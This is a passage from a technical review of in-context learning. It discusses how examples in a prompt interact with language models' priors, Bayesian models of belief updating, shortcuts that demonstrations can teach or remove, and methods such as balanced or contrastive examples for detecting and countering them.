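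The wording of the prompt may matter as much as any of these. Krishna Kumar's prompts kept the ordinary instruction, "Classify the sentiment of the following review as POS or NEG", above the flipped examples. The instruction contradicted the examples, so a model that answered POS for a favourable review was following the instruction. Tuned models should be especially likely to do that. The experiment therefore doesn't test examples alone, and some of the results attributed to fixed label meanings could come from models following the instruction. Wei and colleagues used neutral headings, which did not create this conflict.

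Adding an instruction that agrees with the flipped examples can help, though some of the evidence comes from fine-tuned models. In *Fine-Tuned In-Context Learners for Efficient Adaptation*, Bornschein, Lyle and colleagues (2025) flipped the answers to yes-or-no questions about whether a set of directions leads back to the starting point. Gemma 2 models had great difficulty learning the reversal from examples in the prompt and did better after fine-tuning. Results improved significantly again when the researchers added a sentence, in both training and testing, saying that all the answers were flipped.

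The effect of flipping labels depends on the task. When the labels said whether a sentence was subjective or objective, every model that Wei and colleagues tested, including the smallest, lost accuracy as they flipped more labels. They say the reason is unclear, and none of the other studies explains it. Perhaps a model connects "subjective" with particular sentences less firmly than it connects "positive" with praise, which would make the label's meaning easier to reverse with examples.

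The studies differ in several of these respects at once, so comparing them can't show how much each difference contributes. An experimenter could measure this by giving a base model and its tuned version the same flipped examples, with and without the ordinary instruction, and increasing the number of examples well past eight.

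## Why can a strong prior outweigh the examples in a prompt?

Krishna Kumar stopped at eight flipped examples, when the models' answers were still changing, so we don't know how many examples would have been enough. One way to approach this question is to treat in-context learning as Bayesian inference. In this view, a model behaves as if it held several hypotheses about the task. Each hypothesis starts with a prior, and each demonstration shifts weight toward the hypotheses that predicted its label. A strong default feature corresponds to a hypothesis with a large prior.

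*An Explanation of In-context Learning as Implicit Bayesian Inference* (Xie et al., 2021) derives the idea from how models are trained. To predict the next word of a document, a model must infer what kind of document it is. A short biography, for example, usually moves from a name to a nationality and then to an occupation. When a prompt lists "Albert Einstein was German", "Mahatma Gandhi was Indian" and "Marie Curie was", GPT-3 assigns the highest probability to "Polish". Xie and colleagues attribute this to the model inferring the pattern it learned from biographies, even though no biography switches from person to person as the prompt does.

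### When examples leave the odds unchanged

In the running example, let *h*₁ be the sentiment rule, *h*₂ the punctuation rule and *D* the demonstrations. Bayes' rule gives the relative weight of the two rules after the model has read *D*:

$$\frac{p(h_2 \mid D)}{p(h_1 \mid D)} = \frac{p(h_2)}{p(h_1)} \times \frac{p(D \mid h_2)}{p(D \mid h_1)}$$

The first fraction on the right is the prior odds. The second, the likelihood ratio, compares how probable the demonstrations are under each rule.

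Suppose a model gives the sentiment rule 50 times the prior probability of the punctuation rule and expects 5% of labels to be mistakes. Both rules give each of the sixteen underspecified labels a probability of 0.95, so the likelihood ratio is 0.95¹⁶/0.95¹⁶, which is 1. The odds therefore stay at 50 to 1 for sentiment, and more examples of the same kind would not change them.

Disambiguating examples change the odds. If a favourable review ending in a full stop is labelled 0, that label has a probability of 0.95 under the punctuation rule and 0.05 under the sentiment rule, so each such example multiplies the odds for punctuation by 19. One example cuts the odds for sentiment to 2.6 to 1, and a second puts punctuation ahead by about 7 to 1. Eight would multiply the odds for punctuation by 19⁸, or about 17 billion.

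With eight examples in the prompt, text-davinci-002 still followed punctuation on only 2.0% of the tests. In Bayesian terms, either its prior for sentiment was enormous or it updated far less on each example than an ideal learner would. The second explanation doesn't require an extreme assumption. If a model assigns a 40% chance that any given label is a mistake, each example multiplies the odds in favor of punctuation by only 1.5. Eight examples multiply them by about 26, which is too little to overturn prior odds of 50 to 1 in favor of sentiment.

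The calculation assumes that the reviews, apart from their labels, are equally probable under both rules. That may be wrong, because labels on film reviews on the web probably mark sentiment far more often than punctuation. Lin and Lee (2024), in *Dual Operating Modes of In-Context Learning*, give an example of input text pointing to the wrong task. They showed GPT-3.5 one English question with its Korean translation, then a second English question, "What is the color of banana?" The model answered the second question in Korean instead of translating it.

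*Out of Support, Not Out of Reach* includes a test in which the amount of evidence is known exactly. The possible operations are addition, subtraction and multiplication, and all three give 0 for the inputs 0 and 0, so any number of such examples provides zero evidence for addition over the other two. Other prompts also include examples on which the three answers differ. With sixteen examples, about half of them informative, an ideal learner would leave only 0.03% of its weight on the two wrong operations. Small transformers trained on the task had an error of 10.7%, which fell to 0.9% with 64 examples. They followed the pattern the theory predicts but needed more examples, even though none of the three operations was favored at the start.

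The same paper's results for Qwen models are less consistent. In a task pairing countries with sports, the 235-billion-parameter model's accuracy fell from 26.5% with two ambiguous examples to 20.2% with eight, but rose from 42.1% to 60.2% when the examples identified the rule. But in a task pairing companies with people, a smaller Qwen model improved from 73.5% to 82.0% with ambiguous examples alone. These examples were probably not perfectly ambiguous, and they may also have shown the model the expected answer format.

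### An instruction counts once

On the Bayesian account, an instruction is also evidence, because some instructions are more likely to accompany one task than another. In the theory of *Out of Support, Not Out of Reach*, an instruction adds a fixed amount of evidence, even if the user repeats it before every example, while the evidence from informative examples grows with their number. This fits Kossen and colleagues' finding that telling models about flipped labels helped only when there were few examples.

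*Enough Coin Flips Can Make LLMs Act Bayesian* (Gupta, Corona and colleagues, 2025) tested whether models predict a coin flip better when the prompt states the coin's bias or when it lists example flips. Every model favoured heads from the start. Stating how often the coin landed on heads had little effect on base models, which mostly still gave heads a probability of roughly 60% to 80%. Instruction-tuned models did somewhat better, especially when the stated figure was 0% or 100%. Listing as few as three flips brought the predictions significantly closer to the coin's true bias, but even after 100 flips they did not fully match it.

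However, examples do not always affect a model more than instructions do. In Gavrikov and colleagues' tests with images, one sentence of instruction had far more effect than five examples.

### How many examples would it take?

Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues (2026), in *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering*, turned the account into a formula with numbers that can be fitted to a real model. It compares a target concept *c*, such as "the labels follow punctuation", with its alternative *c′*, given a prompt *x* whose examples all fit *c*:

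$$\log \frac{p(c \mid x)}{p(c' \mid x)} = b + \gamma N^{1-\alpha} + a\,m$$

- *N* is the number of examples.
- *b* is the log of the prior odds. It is negative when the model favours the alternative.
- *γ* sets how much evidence the examples provide.
- *α* sets how quickly additional examples lose value. At 0, the hundredth example counts as much as the first.
- *m* is the strength of any activation steering, which adds a vector to the model's internal activations as it runs, and *a* is how strongly the model responds to it.

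The sigmoid function, 1/(1 + e^(−z)), converts the log-odds *z* into the probability that the model answers in line with *c*. Log-odds of 0 correspond to 50%.

Every example agrees with *c* and contradicts *c′*, so the evidence in the middle term should grow in proportion to *N*, the number of examples. But earlier studies had found that models gain less from each additional example, following a power law, so Bigelow and colleagues multiply *N* by *N*^(−α).

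The target concept overtakes its alternative when the log-odds reach 0. Solving for *N* gives the crossover point:

$$N^* = \left(\frac{-(b + a\,m)}{\gamma}\right)^{1/(1-\alpha)}$$

The table works through two invented cases without steering. Both have *γ* = 0.5 and *α* = 0.5, and only the prior differs.

| Informative examples | Probability with *b* = −4 | Probability with *b* = −6 |
|---|---|---|
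| 0 | 0.02 | 0.002 |
| 16 | 0.12 | 0.02 |
| 64 | 0.50 | 0.12 |
| 144 | 0.88 | 0.50 |
| 256 | 0.98 | 0.88 |

With the weaker prior, sixteen examples raise the log-odds from −4 to −2, and the crossover comes at (4/0.5)² = 64 examples. With the stronger prior, it comes at (6/0.5)² = 144. A prior that is 50% stronger therefore requires more than twice as many examples, because each additional example adds less than the one before. With either prior, a user who stopped at sixteen might conclude that examples don't work for this task.

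The formula predicts probabilities, but feature accuracy measures only which label is more probable. If the model gave the punctuation answer a probability of 12% on every test review, accuracy on punctuation would be zero. It would stay there until the crossover and then jump to 100%. Real reviews vary, so accuracy would rise more gradually, but the probability of the punctuation answer can still increase substantially while accuracy stays near zero.

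### Why steering acts like a change of prior

To build a steering vector, Bigelow and colleagues recorded a model's activations on prompts answered in line with the target concept and on prompts answered the other way. The difference between the two averages is a direction *d* in the model's activation space. They assume that the log-odds of the concept depend linearly on the activations *v*, so that they equal *w*·*v* plus a constant, for some set of weights *w*. Adding *m* times *d* to the activations then gives

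$$w \cdot (v + m\,d) = w \cdot v + m\,(w \cdot d)$$

The last term doesn't contain *v*, so steering shifts the log-odds by the same amount for any text and any number of preceding examples. The same is true of the prior *b*, which is why the researchers interpret steering as a change of prior. In the first invented case, steering that added 2 to the log-odds would lower the crossover from 64 examples to 16.

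The algebra may not justify the word "prior", since a single instruction would also add a constant. The linear assumption also has limits. Steering too strongly moved the models' answers toward 50%, and steering had no clear effect in one small model, Phi-4-mini.

### How well does the formula fit?

The main test used yes-or-no questions about whether the model would say a given statement. The prompt included between 0 and 128 examples, with answers that fit a particular persona, such as someone who believes that life has no meaning. Bigelow and colleagues fitted *a*, *b*, *γ* and *α* separately for each model and persona. On data left out of the fitting, the formula's predictions had an average correlation of 0.98 with the probabilities from Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B, and 0.97 with those from Gemma 2 9B. The formula did as well on a 70-billion-parameter Llama, which needed only a few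 examples to adopt a persona. For personas closer to the models' ordinary behaviour, such as someone interested in science, the correlation was 0.87.

These impressive correlations come from a fairly easy test, which held out whole steering strengths but kept every number of examples in the fitted data. The results show that the formula can fill in the curve for a steering strength left out of the fit, but not that it can predict the effect of 128 examples from the first 16. That prediction would be more useful to someone deciding whether to write more examples.

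An appendix applies the formula to flipped labels. The model classified sentences from financial news as positive, neutral or negative, but the examples gave each label the meaning of another. The correlation was 0.96. The model needed substantially more examples than it did for the personas, which supports the suspicion that eight flipped examples are too few to establish a limit. The slow change could reflect a strong prior for the labels' ordinary meanings, weak evidence from each example, or both.

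### Recognising a known task or learning a new one

A rival explanation is that examples mainly help a model recognise a task it already knows, without teaching it anything about how texts and labels go together. Min, Lyu and colleagues (2022) provide the best-known evidence in *Rethinking the Role of Demonstrations*. They replaced the labels in sixteen demonstrations with random ones. Across 26 datasets and six models, each used in two ways, performance usually fell by no more than five points. Replacing the texts with unrelated sentences, or the labels with random English words, often did more damage. They concluded that the demonstrations mostly show what kinds of text and label to expect.

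The random-label result also fits the Bayesian account. With two classes, about half of the random labels match the ordinary meaning and half match the reversed one, so the labels favour neither meaning and the prediction depends on the prior.

The two readings differ over what happens when a long list of labels consistently contradicts the prior. Extra examples should make little difference if the model only recognises familiar tasks, but if it accumulates evidence, its answers should barely change at first and then switch. The readings also differ over random labels, because a long run of them is evidence that the labels follow no rule. On the Bayesian account, accuracy should therefore eventually fall. Lin and Lee found that it did in several models when they went beyond the 32 examples at which Min and colleagues had stopped.

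They also gave GPT-4 examples of an altered form of addition. The table shows the percentage of its answers that matched each version.

| Number of examples | 0 | 1 | 2 | 4 | 8 | 16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary addition | 25.0 | 63.8 | 66.1 | 50.7 | 20.7 | 14.9 |
| Altered addition | 0.0 | 1.7 | 4.1 | 39.5 | 75.6 | 83.2 |

The first two examples mostly led GPT-4 to use ordinary addition, even though their answers followed an altered rule. By the eighth example, it usually gave the altered answer. Recognizing a familiar task can't alone explain this later shift unless GPT-4 already knew the altered task.

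Lin and Lee's mathematical model includes both stages. Its hypotheses form clusters around familiar tasks. A few examples mainly change the weights of the clusters (recognition), and many examples move the best hypothesis away from the centre of its cluster (learning). A few examples can therefore make a model worse by leading it to the wrong familiar task. This might be why five examples made three of Gavrikov and colleagues' image models less likely to choose the written word, though nobody has tested that explanation. More examples may change the outcome. *In-Context Learning Can Help Vision-Language Models Overcome Training Priors* (2026) reports that demonstrations improved accuracy on pictures that contradict the expected answer, and that the gains grew with model size and the number of examples.

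Pan, Gao and colleagues (2023), in *What In-Context Learning "Learns" In-Context*, measured recognition and learning separately on 16 datasets. With random labels, a model can succeed only by recognising the task. When arbitrary symbols consistently replace the labels, it has to learn which symbol goes with which class. Recognition was about equally good at every model size and number of examples. Learning improved with larger models and more examples, and with 32 examples the largest models did much better with symbols than with random labels. The improvement was smaller on natural language inference than on sentiment.

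Pan and colleagues also noticed that models associate "0" with "negative", so they varied which symbol stood for which class. In the running example, 0 stands for unfavourable reviews, so even digit labels may slightly favour the sentiment rule.

There is some evidence that the two abilities depend on different parts of a model. *Localizing Task Recognition and Task Learning in In-Context Learning* (2025) identifies separate attention heads for each. Removing the recognition heads made recognition collapse, while removing the learning heads mainly reduced accuracy. But Pan and colleagues concede that learning new symbols might be an advanced form of recognition, in which the model maps the pattern back to a concept it already has.

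### Does the account hold when features compete?

The formula implies that enough informative examples will overcome any prior, as long as *α* is below 1. The exception is when the right concept has a prior of zero, which no evidence can raise. Xie and colleagues assume that the model learned the right concept in pretraining. In their experiments, small models pretrained on artificial text with five underlying patterns could pick up any of the five from examples, but failed when the examples followed a new pattern.

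Nobody knows whether GPT-3's hypotheses included "classify reviews by final punctuation." If they didn't, splitting the task into steps might still have helped. *Out of Support, Not Out of Reach* argues that a model can carry out an unfamiliar task as a chain of familiar steps, although errors accumulate. Si and colleagues' explanations used such steps, with the model first naming the final mark and then giving the digit. Their score of 49.5% on punctuation is too ambiguous to show whether this helped.

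A real prompt also leaves more than two hypotheses open, whereas Bigelow and colleagues consider only a concept and its alternative. Another possibility is that the labels follow no rule. With eight underspecified and eight disambiguating examples, and the same 5% allowance for mistakes, the evidence favours "no rule" over sentiment by about 590,000 to 1, but punctuation over "no rule" by only about 29,000 to 1. If punctuation's prior weight were less than 1/29,000 of that of "no rule", the model would stop using sentiment and guess instead. Something like this may explain why disambiguating examples so often left davinci near 50%.

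It is also unclear whether the prior is what made punctuation so hard for text-davinci-002. The model's scores on length and punctuation were almost equally low at first, but eight disambiguating examples helped much more with length. Each example may have provided less evidence about punctuation, which would mean a smaller *γ*. The prior against punctuation could instead have been much stronger than the one against length, since a score near zero doesn't show how strongly the prior disfavors a feature. Distinguishing these explanations would require the model's probabilities at several numbers of examples, but Si and colleagues published only the shares of answers for one number.

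The order of examples is another difficulty. A learner that applied Bayes' rule to independent examples would reach the same conclusion in any order, but in experiments by Kossen and colleagues and by Liu, the last examples had the most influence. Bigelow and colleagues average over 100 random sequences of examples, which hides such effects. They acknowledge that the formula fits averages better than individual results, which matters because a user has only one prompt.

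Gupta and colleagues closely matched the models' coin-flip predictions by assuming that the models gradually discount older flips. If each new flip reduces the weight of all earlier ones by a tenth, for example, the whole sequence never counts for more than ten fresh flips, so evidence would stop accumulating. Kossen and colleagues found that confidence levelled off, which would fit this discounting better than a formula in which confidence keeps rising.

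Models can also depart from Bayes' rule by giving their priors too little weight. In an example from *AutoDiscovery* (2025), a model with a strong prior belief read 25 facts supporting that belief and 25 contradicting it. Its confidence fell to 0.51, as if it had held no prior, while a formal calculation gave 0.74. *From Prompts to Posteriors* (Filbry, Melo and Gal, 2026) compared models' updated probabilities with exact answers in tasks such as identifying a fictional protein from test results. The models generally violated Bayes' rule without step-by-step reasoning, but came close to the exact answers when they could reason and run code. These tasks involve revising beliefs about facts, which may work differently from settling on a labelling rule.

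Examples may also make a model rely more on information it already has, rather than change the weights it gives to hypotheses. In *Few-Shot Demonstrations Elicit the Use of In-Context World Representations in LLMs*, Matsutani, Kojima and colleagues (2026) returned to the hidden-grid task on which Lepori and colleagues' models had done poorly. Accuracy improved when they added up to 32 complete worked cases, each with its own arrangement of words. The layout of the grid was equally easy to read from the models' activations with or without the worked cases. But erasing it harmed the answers more when the worked cases were present, so the cases had made the models rely more on the layout information they already had. A formula fitted only to the models' answers could not distinguish this from a change of belief about the task, because both would appear as a rise in log-odds.

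## Do examples in the prompt remove shortcuts or teach new ones?

Demonstrations can make a model rely more on the information the user wants it to use, as the worked cases did in the hidden-grid task. They can also make it rely on a pattern the user never noticed. Song and colleagues call a shortcut "instinctive" if the model brings it from training and "acquired" if it comes from the demonstrations. When a user wants reviews classified by punctuation, text-davinci-002's reliance on sentiment is an instinctive shortcut. If every favourable review in a prompt happens to mention food, a model could acquire a shortcut based on mentions of food.

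### Planting a cue in the demonstrations

Tang, Kong and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models Can be Lazy Learners*, deliberately planted shortcuts in prompts. Each prompt had four demonstrations, such as film reviews labelled positive or negative. They added a trigger unrelated to sentiment to every demonstration with one of the labels, say positive. The trigger was either a common word or the sentence "This is a shortcut." The demonstrations were therefore underspecified, because both the sentiment and the trigger predicted the label.

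At test time, the researchers added the trigger to reviews with the other label, so that sentiment and the trigger pointed to different answers. The table shows by how many percentage points the trigger lowered accuracy for four sizes of OPT, a family of base models from Meta. The last two columns are averages over three sets of reviews and one set of offensive posts.

| Model | SST-2 accuracy, no trigger | SST-2 loss, word | SST-2 loss, sentence | Average loss, word | Average loss, sentence |
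|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OPT 1.3B | 90.1% | 5.8 | 21.8 | 8.8 | 29.6 |
| OPT 2.7B | 86.1% | 0.8 | 27.4 | 5.4 | 30.9 |
| OPT 6.7B | 93.5% | 8.5 | 23.6 | 9.4 | 29.5 |
| OPT 13B | 96.0% | 20.6 | 33.7 | 18.9 | 32.9 |

When the trigger was a single word, models usually still classified reviews by sentiment. OPT 13B labelled about 75% of the SST-2 reviews correctly despite the misleading word. A trigger sentence had a stronger effect. On a set of product reviews, it cut OPT 2.7B's accuracy from 89.3% to 30.7%, so the model mostly followed the trigger. Adding triggers only to the demonstrations, or only to the test reviews, changed accuracy by about six points at most, so the loss came from the trigger appearing in both rather than from any damage it did to the text.

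Even a rare or subtle cue could lower accuracy. In prompts with eight demonstrations, a trigger in one of them reduced accuracy more than a trigger in four. Rewriting one class in Shakespearean or Biblical English also worked as a cue, and this is closer to what might happen by accident in real data. Good demonstrations didn't prevent the loss of accuracy, since the main experiment used the ten prompts per dataset that had scored best on ordinary reviews.

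### Did larger models rely on the cues more?

Tang and colleagues conclude that larger models are more likely to use shortcuts. The word trigger results support this for the largest model, OPT 13B, whose average loss was about twice that of any smaller OPT model. The sentence trigger results offer little support, because the average loss was close to 30 points at every size, and OPT 13B lost the least on the product reviews.

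The same paper reports that the trend also holds for information extraction, but its numbers don't show this for OPT. In one task, the models had to find a film director's name in a question. The demonstrations marked the director's name with a trigger, but the test questions had the trigger around an actor's name instead. When the trigger was a word, OPT 1.3B lost 15.6 points and OPT 13B lost only 6.6.

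Song and colleagues' survey lists several other studies that found larger models more prone to shortcuts. It links this trend to Pan and colleagues' finding that larger models are better at learning new pairings of texts and labels. This is plausible because a model that learns more from its demonstrations should also learn more of their accidental patterns. But Tang and colleagues' own evidence comes from models released in 2019 and 2022 and depends heavily on one model and one type of trigger.

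Researchers still test models with planted cues. In one test from *How Does Alignment Tuning Shape Representations of Sycophancy and Related Cue-Induced Biases*, the questions in the demonstrations end with the word "squares", which coincides with a particular answer letter.

### Length as a shortcut

Real prompts seldom state a shortcut explicitly, but the example texts in one class may well be longer than those in the other. Schoch and Ji (2025), in *In-Context Learning (and Unlearning) of Length Biases*, tested whether models learn to associate length with class from such examples. They used seven two-class datasets covering inference, sentiment and paraphrase, and five models from 2.7 to 8 billion parameters, including Llama 3 8B and Mistral 7B.

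Each prompt used the eight longest texts of one class and the eight shortest of the other as demonstrations. All the labels were correct, so either the real task or text length could explain them. Schoch and Ji then sorted the test texts into six groups by length and measured accuracy on each class in each group. If a prompt contained only short examples of a class, a length bias would make the model more accurate on short texts of that class than on long ones.

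The models did show this pattern, generally from about eight demonstrations. It strengthened as the number rose towards 32, even though the length difference between the classes shrank as the researchers drew more texts. On one dataset, the average difference fell from 431 words to 260. A difference of only two or three words was enough to produce some bias on HANS, the test set built to defeat the word-overlap rule. Across OPT models from 350 million to 6.7 billion parameters, bias did not consistently rise or fall with model size.

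Schoch and Ji measured how accuracy changed with length, and accuracy can vary this way even when a model mostly does the intended task. Their result is therefore compatible with Si and colleagues' finding that GPT-3 almost always classified by sentiment rather than length.

The effect of adding demonstrations is harder to explain. For Tang and colleagues' triggers, the loss shrank as the number of demonstrations rose from two to eight. An ideal Bayesian learner would show no such trend, because all of these examples fit both the shortcut and the intended rule. A planted sentence may stand out in a single example, so further examples may mainly help the model with the real task. Length is noticeable only by comparison, so a model may need several texts before it can use length as a cue. Nobody has tested this explanation by varying both planted sentences and length in the same experiment.

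### Undoing a shortcut with examples

Schoch and Ji also ran the experiment in the other direction. They fine-tuned models on 200 examples in which one class had short texts and the other had long ones, which gave the models a length bias. They then put sixteen demonstrations in the prompt, without further training. One set of demonstrations reversed the pattern, giving long texts to the class that had short ones in training, and another was a random sample.

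In Llama 3 8B, the random demonstrations counteracted the bias, while the reversed ones overcorrected and taught the model the opposite bias. The table lists how many of the sixteen labels each rule gets right, which may explain these results.

| Rule | Reversed lengths | Random sample |
|---|---|---|
| The real task | 16 | 16 |
| The length rule from fine-tuning | 0 | about 8 |
| The opposite length rule | 16 | about 8 |

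The reversed demonstrations rule out the old length shortcut, but they fit a new one as well as they fit the real task. Only the random sample counts against both length rules. Schoch and Ji therefore recommend balanced demonstrations over ones chosen to oppose a known bias.

This is the strongest direct evidence that examples in a prompt can override a shortcut a model has already learned. The reversed demonstrations are especially convincing because they moved the model towards the opposite length preference, whereas a general weakening of the fine-tuned bias would have moved it towards no preference.

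This result may not extend to preferences from pretraining. Schoch and Ji trained the length rule into the model with only two hundred examples, through a small set of added weights. The model had already learned a great deal about language, so the random demonstrations may only have restored an ability that fine-tuning had suppressed. Schoch and Ji similarly suggest that the demonstrations may draw out knowledge of the task from pretraining. A user who wants text-davinci-002 to classify by punctuation needs it to depart from what pretraining favours, and eight clear counterexamples had almost no effect in that case.

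*Inverse Scaling in Test-Time Compute* (2025) reports a result that fits this reading. Reasoning models predicted students' grades from several facts about them. Without examples, longer reasoning led some models to give less weight to study hours, a sensible predictor, and more to irrelevant facts. With examples in the prompt, the models kept relying on study hours however long they reasoned. The examples helped the models keep using a feature they already tended to favour, which is easier than getting them to use one they don't.

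### Choosing balanced demonstrations

A random sample of examples tends to share the imbalances of the data it comes from. In *Explore Spurious Correlations at the Concept Level in Language Models*, Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2023) looked at how often reviews that mention a concept such as food, music or price are positive. Across four review datasets, positive reviews made up a large share for ten of the twelve concepts. The imbalance was especially strong for food in Yelp reviews and music in IMDb reviews.

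They then gave GPT-3.5 two kinds of prompt. In the biased one, the demonstrations that mentioned the concept all had its usual label, and those that didn't had the other labels. In the balanced one, the labels were evenly spread whether or not the concept appeared. To measure the effect, they compared accuracy with and without the concept, separately for each class:

$$\text{bias} = \Delta_1 - \Delta_0$$

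Δ₁ is the model's accuracy on positive texts that mention the concept minus its accuracy on positive texts that don't, and Δ₀ is the same difference for negative texts. If mentioning food raises accuracy on positive reviews from 85% to 95% and lowers it on negative ones from 85% to 70%, the bias, Δ₁ − Δ₀, is 10 − (−15) = 25 points. This bias would barely show in overall accuracy, because the gain and the loss partly cancel out. The biased prompts produced more skewed predictions than the balanced ones.

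Adding demonstrations makes it less likely that an irrelevant feature will match the labels by chance. If half of all texts have such a feature, the chance that it matches all *n* labels, in one direction or the other, is 2/2ⁿ. With 100 independent features like this, an average of about twelve would fit four demonstrations perfectly, and fewer than one would fit eight. Almost certainly none would fit sixteen. But adding demonstrations won't remove a correlation that runs through the whole dataset, and will only show it more clearly.

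Labels need balancing as well. Qwen3 8B labelled 42% of the dogs correctly when seven of Liu's eight demonstrations had the label "cat", and none when all eight did. Demonstrations can also worsen a larger model's bias toward one label. *Bias and Reliability in Learning-Style Inference from Student--AI Dialogues* (2026) asked GPT-4o to sort students into "sensing" and "intuitive" learners. With labelled examples in the prompt, GPT-4o recognised 112 of the 114 sensing learners and none of the 39 intuitive ones, a stronger bias than it had shown without examples. Always answering "sensing" would have scored slightly better. The examples didn't correct the bias, though the dialogues may contain little information about learning style.

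*On the Limitations of Dataset Balancing* (2022) argues that even when each word in the training data is balanced across labels, combinations of words can still predict the label. For example, in a set of four reviews, "good" and "not bad" are labelled positive, and "bad" and "not good" are labelled negative. Each word appears equally often with both labels, but "not good" appears only with the negative one. A sentiment classifier should use this combination, so removing every such correlation would also remove the information it needs for the task.

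In *Comparable Demonstrations are Important in In-Context Learning*, Fan, Tian and colleagues (2023) edit a text as little as possible to change its label, then show the model both versions. The two versions share their topic, style and most of their words, so none of these can predict the label, and nobody has to list the unwanted features. Such pairs reduced the bias from demonstrations and helped most on test data unlike the examples.

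A user who wants the model to classify reviews by punctuation could show each review twice, once with an exclamation mark and the label 1 and once with a full stop and the label 0. The user has to know the intended feature but doesn't have to guess which shortcut the model might use.

Perfect balance keeps demonstrations from teaching a new shortcut, but a model can keep using one it already had. Si and colleagues' disambiguating examples balanced sentiment in this way, and text-davinci-002 still labelled inputs by sentiment.

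### Explaining every possible label

Honda and Oka (2025), in *Exploring Explanations Improves the Robustness of In-Context Learning*, consider balancing demonstrations impractical because it requires knowing the harmful concept in advance. Their prompt instead follows each demonstration's pair of sentences with one argument for "entailment", one for "neutral" and one for "contradiction", and then gives the correct label. The model writes all three arguments for the new pair before choosing a label. A person has to write only one sample argument per label, and GPT-4o writes the rest.

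These explanations are meant to stop the model from settling on the first plausible answer. Unlike the explanations in Si and colleagues' prompts, they don't name the feature the model should use.

Honda and Oka tested five models on ten test sets, using eight demonstrations. Eight of the test sets, including HANS, were "shifted", meaning that patterns common in the demonstrations' source no longer predict the label. The other two, SNLI (inference) and QQP (paraphrase), came from the same source as the demonstrations. Each cell gives accuracy in per cent, first with ordinary demonstrations and then with explanations added for every label.

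| Model | Average of eight shifted sets | SNLI | QQP |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 72.33 → 77.16 | 90.95 → 90.25 | 83.65 → 78.85 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 74.38 → 76.25 | 89.80 → 82.70 | 83.00 → 80.65 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 68.67 → 75.28 | 87.15 → 84.00 | 81.05 → 81.55 |
| Phi-4 14B | 70.30 → 74.84 | 85.45 → 80.45 | 81.10 → 70.75 |
| DeepSeek-R1 8B | 58.94 → 62.03 | 59.55 → 66.10 | 74.25 → 74.15 |

Every model improved on the shifted sets, by 2 to 7 points on average, but most lost accuracy on the familiar sets. Some of that loss would be expected if the models had stopped using shortcuts, because shortcuts work on familiar data. Honda and Oka suggest that the generated explanations may also differ from how the original annotators chose their labels.

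Much of the improvement seems to come from reasoning before answering. On the three hardest shifted sets, GPT-4o averaged 64.4% with ordinary demonstrations and 68.8% when the prompt asked it to think step by step. Demonstrations with explanations for every label raised the average to 70.9%. Asking for reasons for each label without demonstrating them did no better than the step-by-step request, because GPT-4o often didn't give the reasons.

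The method is also slower and more expensive. With GPT-4o, the time per text rose from 0.38 to 1.83 seconds and the cost from $0.0009 to $0.0043. It suits only tasks with a small, fixed set of labels.

Choosing better demonstrations helped less than explanations did. Honda and Oka compared their explanation-based method with one that searches up to 44,000 labelled examples for a varied set resembling the test text. For GPT-4o, the search raised the average on the shifted sets by 1.1 points, while the explanations raised it by 4.8. The search selects for variety and similarity, neither of which ensures that the examples contradict a shortcut. A user who doesn't know what the shortcut is can't deliberately choose examples that contradict it either.

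### Finding the shortcut first

Users can automate part of the search for unknown shortcuts. Tang and colleagues masked each word of a prompt in turn and measured how the model's performance changed, and the planted triggers stood out as unusually important. This method works for single words, but it would not reveal shortcuts based on length or writing style.

Ravuru and Srivastava's UNMASK system covers a wider range of features, in three steps:

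1. A language model reads examples without their labels and proposes surface patterns that shouldn't matter for the task. It writes each as a short piece of code that returns true or false for any text, such as whether two sentences share more than two words.
2. The system runs this code on labelled data, removes near-duplicates and keeps the patterns that predict a label in two separate portions of the data.
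3. GPT-4o edits texts to remove a pattern while keeping their meaning, and a second model checks the edits. If the classifier's probability for the associated label then falls significantly, the system concludes that the classifier was using the pattern.

On the inference dataset MNLI, the first step produced 625 candidates and the second reduced them to ten. The third showed that BERT used nine of these and RoBERTa six. The list included the word-overlap and negation patterns that earlier researchers had found by hand. In an audit of 100 accepted edits, 94 kept the correct label, so most of the measured effects probably don't come from changes in meaning.

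The toxic comment dataset's creators had marked eight identity groups whose mention might act as a shortcut. Without access to these marks, UNMASK found patterns that covered six of the groups, missing only "male" and "female". A simpler method that ranks single words by their association with a label returned only insults.

Ravuru and Srivastava tested only classifiers that they had fine-tuned, and used 5,000 examples to find the patterns. A prompt has far fewer, but a user could still run the same pieces of code over sixteen demonstrations and see which ones match every label. Even a coincidental match matters, because the model has no other examples to contradict it. The editing step should also work on any prompted model that reports its probabilities, though nobody has tried this.

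The system misses whatever a short piece of code can't express, which Ravuru and Srivastava say includes topic, style and meaning. It therefore misses some of the cues that models used most readily in other experiments, such as the source of a review or Shakespearean English. Zhou and colleagues' approach could fill part of this gap. They had ChatGPT list the concepts in each text and mark where they occurred, and for one concept with human annotations, ChatGPT's labels matched 90.4% of the time. But the researchers still had to decide which concepts should be irrelevant.

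Automation can't fully settle which features count as shortcuts. On film reviews, UNMASK's statistical step flagged words such as "stupid" and "brilliant" as possible shortcuts, though reviewers use them to express sentiment. The editing step showed that the classifier didn't depend on any of the word lists that step could test, so the system discarded them. But if a user wanted to classify the same reviews by punctuation, those words would be evidence of a shortcut to avoid.

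## Do prompts remove shortcuts when models judge answers or screen job applicants?

In some uses of language models, people already know what the shortcut is. Developers often have one model judge the answers of others, and these judges tend to favour long or neatly formatted answers. Employers use models to screen job applicants, and the name on a CV can influence the decision. In both cases the user can describe the task and tell the model which feature to ignore.

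### Judges that favour formatted answers

Soumik (2026), in *Judging the Judges*, tested five judges released in 2024 and 2025. Each of 50 questions had two answers with the same content, one in plain paragraphs and the other in Markdown, which adds headings, lists and bold type. The judge could choose either answer or call a tie, and it saw each pair in both orders. The bias score is

$$b = P(\text{chooses formatted}) - P(\text{chooses plain})$$

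It is 1 if the judge always chooses the formatted answer and −1 if it always chooses the plain one. It is 0 if the judge always calls a tie or chooses each answer equally often.

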